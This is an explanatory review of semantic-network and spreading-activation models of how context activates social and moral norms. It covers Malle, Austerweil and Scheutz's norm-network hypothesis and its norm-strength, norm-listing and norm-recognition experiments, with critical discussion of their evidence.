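# Semantic-network models of moral cognition: how context activates norms

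## Semantic networks, norms and activation: the basic ideas

Semantic-network models of moral cognition try to explain how people know, usually without working it out, what they should and should not do. The models propose that people hold norms in memory as linked items, and that recognising a situation brings to mind the norms linked to it. Suppose a phone rings in a quiet library. Its owner whispers "hold on" and goes outside, where she talks in her normal voice. In a supermarket she would have taken the call where she was. DARPA's *Teaching Robots “Manners”* (2017), a news release from the US military's research agency, uses nearly the same case to illustrate a social sense that phone-answering software of the time lacked.

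Psychologists took the network part of this account from research on word meaning, where it is decades older than its use for norms.

### From a tree of concepts to a web

Semantic memory is memory for general knowledge, such as what a robin is or what libraries are for. In 1969 Allan Collins and Ross Quillian modelled it as a tree in which each concept is a node. "Robin" sits below "bird", "bird" sits below "animal", and each fact is attached to the most general node for which it holds. "Has wings" is attached to "bird", so nobody needs to store it again for robins, sparrows and gulls. A person climbs one link to confirm that robins have wings and two to confirm that robins breathe, so the second check should take longer. Steyvers and Tenenbaum report in *The Large-Scale Structure of Semantic Networks* (2005) that response times often fitted predictions of this kind, but they consider the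 tree a poor general model. It suits categories such as classes of animals, and even there it works only for typical members. It also cannot link "library" directly to "librarian", because buildings and people sit on different branches.

Collins and Loftus (1975), in *A Spreading-Activation Theory of Semantic Processing*, replaced the strict tree with a network in which any two concepts can share a link if people associate them directly. Thinking of a concept activates its node, and some of that activation passes along the links to neighbouring nodes. A search of memory succeeds when activation from two starting points meets. The same process accounts for priming, the effect of an earlier stimulus on a later response, because a node that has already received some activation is easier to reach. Quillian had designed the original theory to show how one might build human knowledge into a computer,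 and it was fitted to experimental results later.

### Two steps of spreading activation

A simple rule captures the process. At each step, for every node:

new activation = retained activation + sum of (link weight × neighbour's activation)

A node retains a fixed share of the activation it had a moment before. The link weight measures how strongly two nodes are associated.

This example applies the rule to five nodes, using numbers invented for illustration. Each node keeps half its activation at each step. "Library" links to "be quiet" with weight 0.3 and to "return books" with weight 0.2. "Be quiet" links to "take calls outside" with weight 0.2, and "take calls outside" links to "cinema" with weight 0.1. Someone walks into a library, which sets "library" to 1 and leaves every other node at 0.

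| Node | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| library | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| be quiet | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| return books | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| take calls outside | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| cinema | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At step 1, "be quiet" receives 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. At step 2, it retains half of that (0.15) and receives 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.15 from "library", so it stays at 0.30. "Take calls outside" has no link to "library", but it becomes active at step 2 because "be quiet" passes 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 to it. The cinema would first receive activation (0.006) at step 3.

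The rule is close to the one Siew (2019) uses in *spreadr*, a software package for simulating spreading activation. In Siew's version, a node splits whatever activation it does not retain equally among its neighbours, with no link weights. She concedes that the values chosen in such models are somewhat arbitrary, and asks instead whether the overall pattern holds when the modeller changes them. In the library example, activation cannot reach "take calls outside" before step 2, whatever share each node retains.

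### Why experimenters measure response times

Nobody can observe activation directly, so experimenters infer it from how long a person takes to answer. They assume that the more active a node already is, the less time a person needs to retrieve or recognise what it stands for. Siew makes this explicit by interpreting higher final activation as a faster or more accurate response.

Priming across two links is a good test of the idea because activation has to pass through an intermediate word. McNamara and Altarriba (1988), in *Depth of spreading activation revisited*, tested whether "lion" speeds up responses to "stripes", which it should reach only through "tiger". Balota and Lorch had found the effect two years earlier when people read the second word aloud, but not when they decided whether a string of letters was a real word. McNamara and Altarriba reported it in the real-word task too.

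The same reasoning applies to norms. If seeing a library has already activated "be quiet", people should be quick to recognise that the norm applies there. Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) based an experiment on this expectation in *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*. A fast answer is still only indirect evidence that a node is active, because people also respond quickly to short phrases and familiar words. A useful comparison therefore has to hold factors such as length and familiarity constant, for example by showing people the same phrase in a library and in a stadium.

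### One node per concept, or a pattern over many units

Response times also do not show what the nodes are. In a semantic network, each concept has its own node, and the modeller specifies which nodes are linked. A distributed network is a neural network in which a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and training sets the weights between them. Such a network need not have a single unit for "library". Siew carefully distinguishes the two kinds of network, which are easy to confuse because both consist of units and connections.

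Distributed networks and networks of named nodes can also behave alike. In 1988 the computer scientist James Hendler passed activation over the weights that a distributed network had learned, and got the kind of simple inferences that networks of named nodes were designed to make. So if activation seems to spread from "library" to "be quiet", that is not by itself a reason to think that a person's memory contains a separate node for either.

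### Measuring the shape of a network

Path length and clustering are the two measures of a network's shape that matter most here. Path length is the number of links on the shortest route between two nodes. In the library example, the path length from "return books" to "cinema" is four. Clustering is the proportion of pairs of a node's neighbours that are linked to each other. A node with four neighbours has six such pairs, so if three of them are linked, its clustering is 0.5. The library example has no clustering, because no two neighbours of any node are linked.

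A network has small-world structure when it has short paths, as random networks do, but much more clustering than a random network with as many nodes and links. Steyvers and Tenenbaum found this structure in word associations, a common stand-in for semantic memory. They used a database in which more than 6,000 people had written down the first word that came to mind in response to a cue. They linked two words if at least two people had given one in response to the other, which produced a network of 5,018 words. Each word was linked to 22 others on average (0.44% of the total), yet the average path between two words was about three links and the longest was five. "Volcano" and "ache", for example, are four links apart. Clustering was 0.186, roughly forty times the value for a comparable random network.

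Clustering can affect how activation moves. Some networks link words that sound alike, such as "cat" and "bat". People recognise words with low clustering in these networks faster than words with high clustering. Siew reproduced this difference in simulation. When a word's neighbours have many links to each other, activation circulates among them and less of it returns to the word.

Small-world structure is not unique to minds. Steyvers and Tenenbaum point out that the power grid of the western United States and the network of film actors who have worked together both have it. They also treat every link as equal, and describe their results as groundwork that is still far from a theory of meaning.

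### What counts as a norm

The node "be quiet" represents a norm. Most research on norm networks uses the definition in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019). A norm is an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow it and demand that one another follow it. A norm representation is whatever in a person's mind lets them recognise and follow the norm.

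Both conditions matter. Plenty of people put milk in their coffee, but they do not demand it of one another, so it is a widespread preference. Queuing for the coffee is a norm because people also expect it of each other. The same test separates norms from collective habits. Values such as fairness or dignity cover many kinds of action across many contexts, while a norm prescribes what to do in a particular context.

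The definition does not include punishment, and Malle and colleagues allow that a community might never have needed to punish anyone to maintain a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives sanctions a larger place. It describes norms as a group's rules, which typically appear as regular patterns of behaviour maintained by social sanctions and social pressure.

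Norms are prescriptions (what one should do), prohibitions (what one must not do) or permissions (what one may do). They also vary by degree in prevalence and normative demand. Prevalence is the share of a community that follows a norm, or that a person believes follows it. Normative demand is how strongly the community insists on the norm. For example, talking on the phone in a train and pushing a fellow passenger to the ground both break prohibitions, but people consider pushing more serious.

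English has many terms for these degrees, and Malle, in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (2020), tested whether speakers agree on how strong each term is. In the first of four studies, people ranked 23 terms by strength. The average correlation between one person's ranking and the whole group's was 0.60 for terms of prescription and 0.76 for terms of prohibition. Among the prohibitions, "frowned upon" ranked as weaker than "unacceptable", which ranked as weaker than "forbidden". Among the prescriptions, "expected" ranked as weaker than "required". In a second study, ratings on a numerical scale gave nearly the same order.

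Demand and prevalence usually rise together, but not always. As a norm declines, people may go on insisting on it after many have stopped following it. Nearly everyone may also follow a norm that nobody insists on very strongly, because following it benefits them.

### Moral norms and ordinary ones

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how to distinguish moral norms from other social norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions features people often associate with morality, such as applying to everyone and forbidding unnecessary harm, but leaves the classification open. In 1983, the psychologist Elliot Turiel made a well-known distinction between moral norms and mere conventions. Malle suggests that the two may be prototypes on a continuum. Dependence on context does not settle the matter either. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Normativity*,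 hitting someone is wrong in daily life but expected in a boxing match.

Most experiments on activation use ordinary social norms, partly for practical reasons. Malle and colleagues (2021) chose familiar public scenes, such as a library, a restaurant and a jogging path, because those were the most likely to bring out norms that people share. The gravest norms are also harder to use, because a prohibition that holds everywhere is of little use for testing what a particular place brings to mind. Some beaches permit nudity and others do not, so a beach-goer may need a norm about nudity for the beach at hand. Murder is prohibited on every beach, and Malle and colleagues argue that people therefore need no separate beach norm against it. Results from scenes like libraries and jogging paths may not carry over to norms against cruelty or betrayal.

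### Three claims that need separate evidence

Reza Ghanadan, who managed the research programme for DARPA, described norms as highly specific to context, tied together in networks, and extremely quick to become active. These are three separate claims, although they sound like one idea in the example of the phone in the library. A result can support one of them without bearing on the others.

Context specificity is the claim that norms apply in some contexts and not in others. Researchers can test it by asking people for the norms of many scenes and counting how often the same norm appears in more than one. A norm can be context-specific no matter how long people take to work out that it applies. For example, a tourist who looks up local table manners in a guidebook is still following context-specific norms.

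Fast activation is the claim that recognising a context makes its norms available within moments, without deliberate reasoning. Response times and priming provide evidence about this claim, which need not hold for everything people do with norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports considerable evidence that norms shape thinking in ways people barely notice, but also that people clearly can reason about norms, teach them and question them.

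Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil proposed in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (2017) that people store norms as nodes linked to each other. This claim, network storage, is the hardest of the three to support, because a much simpler arrangement would also explain the other two, that norms are specific to a context and that they are activated quickly. Suppose memory worked like a box of index cards, with one card for each kind of place listing its norms. Someone who recognised a library would quickly retrieve "be quiet", "return books" and "take calls outside" together, even though the norms had no links to each other. To show that the links exist, an experiment has to find an effect that depends on them, such as "be quiet" making "take calls outside" easier to recognise when the library itself cannot account for it.

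## The proposal that norms form a network

The idea that a situation calls up stored expectations is older than the idea of a norm network. In *Scripts, Plans, Goals, and Understanding* (1977), Roger Schank and Robert Abelson described scripts, stored sequences of events for familiar situations. The restaurant script runs from entering and ordering to eating, paying and leaving. Someone who knows it can follow a story in which a man orders soup and later leaves a tip, even if the storyteller never mentions that the soup arrived. A script is one kind of schema, an organised body of knowledge about a type of thing or situation.

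A script mainly covers what will happen, not what should. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri added norms to this picture in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). On her account, people categorize a new situation by comparing it with ones they know, and the category activates a schema with expectations and norms attached. Lending a car to a friend and renting one to a stranger bring different norms to mind, although both involve letting someone else use the car for a while.

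The psychologists Bertram Malle and Joseph Austerweil and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz presented their theory at a robot-ethics conference in 2015 and published it in 2017 as a chapter, *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*. They propose that people learn norms flexibly, although all norms share a general logical format. They also propose that norm representations have more structure than a plain list, that context activates them and that people keep updating them.

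Their definition concerns what is in one person's mind, so it allows for illusory norms. A newcomer may whisper in a museum café because she is convinced that everyone there whispers and expects her to do the same. If she is wrong, the community has no such norm, but anyone predicting her behaviour still has to include the norm she believes in.

### Types, contexts and prevalence

In 2019 Malle and colleagues expanded the theory into six properties of norms. First, a norm's representation has to record whether the norm prescribes, prohibits or permits an action. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) point out in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* that these types guide people differently. A library visitor could list prohibited actions endlessly (juggling, frying fish) without learning what to do there, whereas a single prescription is enough to get her started. This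 gives people a reason to store a place's prescriptions and work out many of its prohibitions only when they need them.

The second property is context sensitivity, where context includes the place, the time of day, the kind of event, the people present and the person's own role. For instance, a librarian may have to ask a noisy reader to leave, while another reader does not. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle report that when people listed prescriptions for eight everyday scenes, 95% of the prescriptions belonged to one scene only, counting just the seven listed most often for each scene.

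The third property is prevalence. Malle and colleagues report rates from 94% for a scene's most common norm down to 21% for its eighth most common. These rates come from norms that people stated when they looked at scenes, not from observed behavior, so they are better evidence that people agree on norms than that they follow them.

### Four studies of norm strength

Graded demand, the fourth property, has the most direct evidence. Malle tested it in the four studies of English terms such as "frowned upon" and "forbidden", using people recruited from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first study, 120 people ranked either prohibition terms or prescription terms by strength. Individual rankings correlated with the group's at 0.76 for prohibitions and 0.60 for prescriptions. For comparison, Malle calculated the same correlation for earlier data in which people had judged how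 good or bad various actions were. It was 0.72 for bad actions and 0.68 for good ones, so people agree on the strength of prohibition terms about as much as they agree on the badness of actions.

About one person in ten produced an order that ran against the group's. Malle left these people out of his later analyses, which was bound to raise the measured agreement. But he reports the figures with and without them, and found that the order of the terms hardly changed.

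In the second study, 393 people rated terms on a scale from 1 to 10. Malle divided the terms between two sets and put a few in both to check whether a word's strength depends on the words around it. The surrounding words made little difference, as the ratings of the shared terms differed by 0.09 points on average between the sets.

In the third study, 202 people imagined joining a new community and learning its norms. They rated prescriptions or prohibitions on a scale from 1 to 11, then rated seven permission terms from −1 (slightly discouraged) to +1 (slightly encouraged). "Permitted" averaged 0.41, "discretionary" −0.05 and "tolerated" −0.25, so participants apparently took "tolerated" as a mild warning against the action.

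In the fourth study, 190 people each ranked and then rated eight terms of one type. Malle kept five terms of each type whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap in either task.

| Prescription | Mean strength (1–11) | Prohibition | Mean strength (1–11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| suggested | 5.36 | frowned upon | 4.25 |
| encouraged | 6.31 | objectionable | 5.89 |
| called for | 7.31 | unacceptable | 7.31 |
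| expected | 8.87 | barred | 9.47 |
| required | 10.30 | forbidden | 10.58 |

(The interval that Malle prints for "frowned upon", 3.94 to 5.08, is not centred on the mean, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint. It does not reach the interval for "objectionable" in any case.)

These results are strong evidence about vocabulary but weaker evidence about norms, because participants didn't rate the norms of an actual place. Malle leaves open whether "unacceptable" has the same strength for every kind of action, and whether the step from "suggested" to "encouraged" is as large as the step from "encouraged" to "called for".

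### Settling conflicts by strength

The size of the steps matters for the fifth property, that people settle conflicts between norms by comparing demand. If a reader in the library collapses, "be quiet" conflicts with "shout for help". A visitor who compares the two norms breaks the weaker one, and to do this she only needs to know which is stronger.

Other conflicts require adding ratings. One course of action may break a single "unacceptable" prohibition, while the alternative breaks two weaker "frowned upon" ones. Using the table's ratings, the two weaker violations add up to 8.50, which is more than the 7.31 for the stronger one. But the sum is meaningful only if the ratings measure amounts that can be added, as weights can. Malle's studies support ranking prohibitions by strength, but not adding their ratings.

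Comparing demand may also misdescribe the easy case. The visitor who shouts for help may not think she has broken a norm, because she understands "be quiet" as never having applied to emergencies. In that case she had nothing to weigh, because the change of context determined which norm applied.

### Nodes, links and a core

Structured storage is the sixth property, and Malle and colleagues are careful about it. They call a network "one plausible organization" and concede that little is known about how people organise norms. Their hypothesis has these parts:

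- Each node is an instruction to act or not to act, with a value for normative demand.
- The link between two nodes is the probability that both norms are active together in the same context.
- Norms that are more widely shared or more important form a core, with the others at the periphery.
- The network has small-world structure, with even more clustering than a word network and fewer links for its size.

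Contexts affect this network only through its links, each of which represents how often some context activates two norms together. Contexts are not nodes here, as "library" and "cinema" were alongside the norms in the five-node example of spreading activation.

Malle and colleagues give no formula for estimating a link from data. The simplest method is to ask people to list a scene's norms and count how often two norms appear in the same list. Here are invented answers from ten people who looked at a picture of a library.

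| Norms in the list | Number of people |
|---|---|
| be quiet, return books, take calls outside | 1 |
| be quiet, return books | 3 |
| be quiet, take calls outside | 3 |
| be quiet | 1 |
| return books | 1 |
| none of these | 1 |

Four of the ten lists contain both "be quiet" and "return books", so the link between them has a weight of 4/10 = 0.40. "Be quiet" and "take calls outside" also appear together in four lists, so their link also has a weight of 0.40. "Return books" and "take calls outside" appear together in one list, so their link has a weight of 0.10. "Be quiet" is the core norm because eight people listed it and it has the strongest links.

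However, a popular norm will appear alongside others even if it has no special connection with them. Eight of the ten people listed "be quiet" and five listed "return books", so chance alone would put the two together in 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 of the lists, which is exactly the weight of their link. For "be quiet" and "take calls outside", chance gives 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, a little below the link's weight of 0.40. Only this second link is evidence that one norm tends to bring the other to mind, and with ten people the evidence is very weak. The lists also come from different people, so the weights might only reflect that some people care about noise and others about books, with no links between norms in anyone's memory.

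The expected clusters have a similar problem. A norm that belongs only to libraries can be active only alongside other library norms, so high context specificity produces tight clusters with few links between them. But a memory that worked like the box of index cards would produce the same clusters. A researcher who linked every pair of norms on the same card would draw a highly clustered network, even though the cards contain no links. Sarathy and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2019 paper, use something close to such a card in their system for teaching norms to machines. Their "norm frame" is a list of norms with the same context and the same type, though their data format can also record dependencies between those norms, such as between a prohibition on yelling and one on talking.

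Short paths are harder to get than clusters because they require some norms that belong to several contexts. When Malle and colleagues collected the ten most common prescriptions for each of eight scenes for their 2020 paper, only five prescriptions appeared in more than one scene, and each of those appeared in exactly two. Joining eight clusters into one network takes at least seven such prescriptions. With five, the network splits into at least three pieces with no paths between them. Longer lists might supply the missing connections, as might prohibitions, which scenes share much more often.

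### Writing a norm as a formula

To put norms into a formal theory, one needs a way to write them down. The obvious way is a conditional:

C → D(A)

C is the context, A is the action, and D is an operator that marks the action as prescribed, prohibited or permitted. For a library, the formula would read "if this is a library, then being quiet is prescribed". Malle and colleagues consider this form unattractive, citing a problem the philosopher Roderick Chisholm raised in 1963.

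In elementary logic, a conditional is true whenever its first part is false, so writing norms as conditionals of this kind does not separate real norms from absurd ones when the condition is unmet. For someone on a beach, "if this is a library, then being quiet is prescribed" and "if this is a library, then shouting is prescribed" are both true. The same problem affects the duties that concerned Chisholm, which arise when someone fails in an earlier duty. A library might require silence, and require those who talk anyway to whisper. As long as a visitor keeps silent, "if you talk, you must whisper" and "if you talk, you must shout" are both true.

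Exceptions also cause trouble. If being in a library is enough to make silence a duty, then silence is a duty even when the library is on fire.

Malle and colleagues therefore suggest writing a norm as a relation between an action and a context, D(A, C), with a value from 0 to 1. A value of 0 means the action is prohibited, 0.5 means it is permitted but optional, and 1 means it is prescribed. In an invented example, D(be quiet, library) is 0.9, D(shout, library) is 0.05 and D(read a newspaper, library) is 0.5. These values apply to libraries in general, whether or not anyone is in one, and a burning library can be treated as a separate context with its own values.

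Prevalence was harder to fit in. The 2019 paper mentions a proposal to treat it as a confidence interval around the demand value, with a wider interval for a less prevalent norm. This mixes prevalence with demand, which the theory otherwise keeps separate. If many cyclists ride through red lights while everyone agrees that they must not, the low prevalence would widen the interval even though nobody doubts the demand. In the 2020 paper, Malle and colleagues give prevalence its own place in the formula, alongside the community, the context, the action and the operator with its strength. They also mention a scale from −1 to +1, on which permission is zero and a norm's strength is its distance from zero.

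### Does a single line make sense?

Both versions of the scale use a single line from the strongest prohibition to the strongest prescription. There is a logical case for this, since prescribing silence means prohibiting noise. A community that puts silence at 0.9 should therefore put noise at 0.1, and if silence is optional, noise is too. Malle's third study also gives some support for the middle of the line, as permission terms ranged from slight encouragement to slight discouragement.

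But Malle's data do not show that prescriptions and prohibitions belong on a single scale. Different people rated the two sets of terms, each on its own scale from 1 to 11, and Malle joined the scales afterwards. People rated the permission terms on a scale that ran from discouraged to encouraged, so they could only answer along a single line. A fairer test would ask the same people to rate separately how strongly the community prescribes each action and how strongly it prohibits it. If a single scale is enough, the second rating should add no information to the first.

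The line is most ambiguous at its midpoint. A value of 0.5 could mean that everyone regards an action as optional, or it could be the average for a community in which half the members demand the action and half forbid it, or the best guess of a visitor who has no idea. A person would be wise to behave differently in each case.

Sarathy and colleagues avoid the problem by using separate operators for obligatory, forbidden and permissible actions, each with an interval that shows how sure the learner is. In their library example, "talking is obligatory" has an interval from 0 to 0.3, so the obligation probably does not apply. On the single line, a value that low would mean that talking is prohibited. Their system gives the prohibition its own interval, which runs from 0.3 to 0.6 because the learner has seen little evidence either way.

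Prescriptions and prohibitions also differ in the listing data. In the 2020 paper, 87.5% of the common prescriptions were unique to one scene, compared with 46% of the common prohibitions, which is surprising if the two are opposite ends of one dimension. A single number can summarise a norm on which people agree, but it leaves out what matters most about a disputed or unfamiliar norm.

### From a scene to its norms

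The formulas contain a context, C, but a person has to work out which context she is in. The 2017 chapter presents two models of how doing so activates norms, and Malle and colleagues describe both again in 2019.

In context-first activation, a person uses what she perceives to work out what kind of situation it is, and this activates the whole set of norms for that situation. Malle and colleagues suggest that people combine the features they perceive into an overall estimate of how likely it is that the situation is of a given kind. They reject a checklist on which every feature must be present, since a library without desks is still a library.

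Bayes' rule is one way to infer the setting from cues. A woman enters an unfamiliar room that is equally likely to be a library, a bookshop or a café, and sees long shelves of books. If 90% of libraries, 90% of bookshops and 10% of cafés have them, the probability of "library" rises from 33% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) = 47%, the same as "bookshop". Then she sees people reading at desks, which she would expect in 80% of libraries, 10% of bookshops and 20% of cafés. Multiplying the figures for each place gives 0.72, 0.09 and 0.02, which raises "library" to 0.72 / 0.83 = 87%. (The calculation assumes that within each kind of place, shelves and readers occur independently.) Once the probability reaches some threshold, she takes the room to be a library, and the norms "be quiet", "return books" and "take calls outside" become active as a set.

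In feature-first activation, the features of a library activate norms without the visitor first having to identify the room as a library. The shelves activate "put books back where you found them", the readers activate "keep your voice down", and the phone in her hand activates "switch off the ringer". On this model, people arrive at the right combination of norms for a library because shelves, readers and phones happen to occur together there.

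Either model of activation could work without links between norms, since a context could activate every norm on its index card and a feature could activate a norm directly. Someone could therefore accept either model and still reject the network hypothesis.

The models' predictions differ most clearly for mixed scenes, such as a party with music in a library where a few people are still reading. Under context-first activation, a guest who takes the scene for a party has mostly party norms in mind. Under feature-first activation, she has some of both in mind, because the music activates party norms and the readers activate "keep your voice down."

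They also differ over norms that depend on where an object is. People borrow books from a library but buy them from a shop. If books alone activated "return books", the norm would come to mind in the shop too. A defender of feature-first activation can answer that other features, such as the shop's till and the library's loans desk, activate the right norm in each place. But the more such combinations of features the model needs, the more it resembles one in which recognising the place as a library activates the norm.

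The accounts also differ on timing. Experiments could test whether norms become active together once a person has recognised the place, or one by one as she notices each feature.

Malle and colleagues also describe a mixture of the two, as a way for a robot to recognise contexts faster. A few striking objects activate a few norms, and the robot uses those norms to guess the context, then looks for further features to confirm it. If people do the same, some of the first norms to come to mind would help much more than others. "Return books" would make it almost certain that the room is a library, whereas "be quiet" would also fit a cinema or a church.

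## Asking people to list and recognise the norms of a scene

Researchers can find out which norms a place brings to mind by showing people a picture of it and asking them. Malle and colleagues did this in their 2021 paper, using two tasks they designed. In the norm generation task, people look at a scene and list the norms that apply there. In the norm recognition task, they look at a scene, read a series of actions and judge whether a norm covers each one. The tasks roughly correspond to recall and recognition in memory research, where people find it harder to write down the words they have studied than to pick them out of a longer list.

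The listing task is adapted from research on how people classify places. Tversky and Hemenway (1983), in *Categories of Environmental Scenes*, developed a taxonomy of the settings in which people act. They asked participants to list activities that were "appropriate" in various scenes and treated the systematic answers they got as evidence about scene categories. Malle and colleagues think the answers are also evidence about norms.

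*Visual scenes are categorized by function* (2016) tests whether people recognise what kind of place they are looking at by what one can do there. If they do, a picture of a kitchen may bring cooking to mind because kitchens are for cooking, rather than because the picture activates a norm. An experiment on norms therefore has to separate what people should do in a place from what they can do or usually do there.

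### Listing norms for eight scenes

Malle and colleagues began with 40 familiar settings and chose eight public ones, in two sets of four. One set was a vegetable harvest, a jogging path, a restaurant and a public restroom. The other was a cave, a beach, a boardroom and a library.

The analysis covered answers from 119 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace. Each person saw one set of four pictures and answered the same question about each picture. The question was "What are you supposed to do here?" for prescriptions, "What are you allowed to do here?" for permissions and "What are you not allowed to do here?" for prohibitions. A sentence before each picture gave the person a role, such as farm worker. People then had up to 60 seconds to type as many answers as they could.

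Two coders grouped answers that meant nearly the same thing, such as "be quiet" and "don't talk". Malle and colleagues defined agreement on a norm as the percentage of people answering that question about that scene who listed it. For each scene and question, they took the ten norms with the highest agreement, which gave 80 norms of each type. They then counted how many of the 80 appeared in only one scene's top ten.

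| Norm type | Norms listed per scene | Average agreement on top ten | Unique to one scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 6.37 | 37% | 87.5% |
| Permissions | 7.03 | 38% | 82.5% |
| Prohibitions | 4.95 | 27% | 48.8% |

(Their 2020 paper puts the last figure at 46%, probably from an earlier count of the same lists.)

People listed fewer prohibitions than prescriptions even when Malle and colleagues controlled for the length of the answers. They also agreed less about prohibitions, mainly because no prohibition was as popular as the most popular prescriptions.

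The percentages of unique norms support context specificity, but the figure of 87.5% counts two kinds of norm. "Be quiet" can be unique to the library because people may make noise in the other seven places, while "check out books" is unique because hardly anywhere else lends books. Only the first kind shows a community demanding different things in different places.

The figure also depends on where the researchers cut off the lists. When Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle counted the top seven norms, 95% of prescriptions were unique, so extending the count to ten lowered the share. The choice of scenes matters too. A cave and a boardroom have little in common, whereas eight kinds of eating place would presumably share norms about paying and waiting to be served. Malle and colleagues make the same comparison but write that their distinct scenes may have made specificity *lower* than eight eating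 places would. That looks like a slip, since similar places should share more norms. But the researchers are right that even formal and informal restaurants have some norms of their own.

### Small groups and a larger replication

The 119 people were divided among three questions and two sets of pictures, so only about 20 people answered each question about each scene. One person's answer therefore changes a norm's agreement by about five percentage points, and a norm near the bottom of a top ten may have been typed by only three or four people. That makes the count of unique norms rather noisy.

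Malle and colleagues therefore ran a replication with 120 people per norm type and 30 seconds per scene. They again found fewer prohibitions than prescriptions, with less agreement about them and less specificity. They also replaced "not allowed" with "forbidden", in case the word "not" had slowed people down, but the difference between prescriptions and prohibitions remained. For prescriptions, results were consistent whether people were asked what one "should" do, is "obligated" to do or is "required" to do.

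The replication also included two questions that had nothing to do with norms. When Malle and colleagues asked what people would *want* to do in each place, the answers overlapped with the prescriptions but were clearly distinguishable from them. When they asked what came to mind, the answers were very different. For the restaurant, only one of the ten most common prescriptions shared its content with any of the ten most common free associations. (This also matters for researchers who try to read norms off word associations.)

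Malle and colleagues conclude that the listing task elicits "genuine norm representations" and not associations with the picture. Their control, which asks people what comes to mind, does rule out the possibility that people ignore the question and type whatever the picture suggests. But people shown a restaurant may well answer "food" or "candles" in the control, which could not appear on any list of norms because they are not actions. A closer control would ask what people usually do there. If that question produced the same list as "What are you supposed to do here?", the task might be measuring knowledge of typical behaviour rather than knowledge of norms.

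People are allowed to do whatever they must do, so every prescription could also appear on a list of permissions. Yet half of the five most common prescriptions for each scene were missing from that scene's common permissions. People evidently took "supposed to" and "allowed to" as different questions. This is some evidence that they weren't just listing the usual activities, because they would then have had little reason to distinguish the two.

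### Early answers and common answers

People tended to list more widely shared norms earlier, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between a norm's position in people's lists and the agreement on it was −0.26, which is negative because norms with higher agreement had lower position numbers. Squaring the correlation shows that position accounts for about 7% of the variation in agreement.

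In the permission lists reported by Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017) in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, for example, 84% of people listed reading for the library and 68% listed studying, at average positions of 2.1 and 1.8. Only 32% listed "being quiet", at an average position of 7.5. This is understandable because people were asked what one is allowed to do in a library, and they don't usually describe a duty as something they are allowed to do.

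Malle and colleagues take the order in which people list norms as a hint of structure, with the most widely shared norms the easiest to retrieve. That order is equally compatible with a network that has a core and with a stored list of library norms that puts the most familiar ones first.

### Recognising norms one at a time

Listing is slow, and people leave out things they know. In the recognition task, people only had to press a key for "yes" or "no". Malle and colleagues showed each person four scenes, with 14 actions per scene. Seven were local actions, which people in the listing study had often named for that scene, and seven were nonlocal actions, which people had often named for a different scene. For permissions in the library, reading and studying were local, while running (from the jogging path) and washing hands (from the public restroom) were nonlocal.

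Each person answered one question throughout, such as "Are you supposed to do this here?" or "Are you forbidden to do this here?" If scenes activate their norms, people should accept local actions faster than nonlocal ones.

Malle and colleagues recruited 360 people, of whom 350 finished. They removed 11 whose response times were mostly impossibly short or very long, and another 17 who had said "yes" to five or fewer of their 28 local actions. Those 17 had probably misunderstood the task or weren't trying, but leaving them out was bound to raise the "yes" rate for local actions. The table gives the results for the other 322.

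| Norm type | "Yes" to local actions | "Yes" to nonlocal actions | Time for "yes", local | Time for "yes", nonlocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 95% | 51% | 1087 ms | 1330 ms |
| Permissions | 98% | 65% | 1095 ms | 1318 ms |
| Prohibitions | 83% | 68% | 1522 ms | 1374 ms |

For prescriptions, people accepted local actions about a quarter of a second faster than nonlocal ones, and the result for permissions was similar. But for prohibitions, local actions took about 150 milliseconds longer than nonlocal ones.

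People agreed more in this task than in the listing task. Even the five most common prescriptions and permissions appeared in only 30% to 75% of lists, but almost everyone accepted the local actions when they saw them. So someone who leaves a norm off a list may still know it.

About half the time, people said that a nonlocal prescription, meaning one from another scene, applied in the scene they were shown. This makes norms look less specific than they did in the listing task. Malle and colleagues conclude that a norm can apply, perhaps weakly, in places where nobody thinks to mention it. For example, Sarathy and colleagues list walking as a nonlocal permission for the library. Libraries allow walking, but it doesn't come to mind when people think about libraries.

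The nonlocal actions are better evidence of context specificity than the count of unique norms, because the same action appears with different scenes. Sarathy and colleagues report that people clearly considered running acceptable on the jogging path and unacceptable in the library. Running is physically possible in both places, so here the norm must differ.

### One data set, described twice

The 2017 and 2021 papers very probably describe the same recognition experiment, so the later one is probably not an independent confirmation of the earlier. Both report 360 recruits from the same marketplace, the same eight scenes and six question wordings, and the same division of 14 actions into seven and seven. Sarathy and colleagues, who focus on permissions, report that people accepted 97.2% of local actions and 66.1% of nonlocal ones. Malle and colleagues report 98% and 65%, and a different method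 of averaging could explain the discrepancy. The response times for local permissions also match, at about 1100 milliseconds in the earlier paper and 1095 in the later one.

The listing data also appear to overlap, although Sarathy and colleagues report 100 people. Their percentages for the library match 16, 13, 9 and 6 people out of 19, and those for the jogging path would fit a group of 15. Dividing 100 people six ways would give groups of about that size. The two papers should therefore count as one body of evidence. Sarathy and colleagues mainly add an algorithm that learns norms from the recognition answers.

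The real replications are the larger listing study and a second recognition study, which used new scenes and was still under way in 2021. Both come from the same research group.

### What the response times measure

The evidence for activation is the 243-millisecond difference in response time between local and nonlocal prescriptions, not the response times themselves. Malle and colleagues suggest that the scene may activate its prescriptions "right when the image appears".

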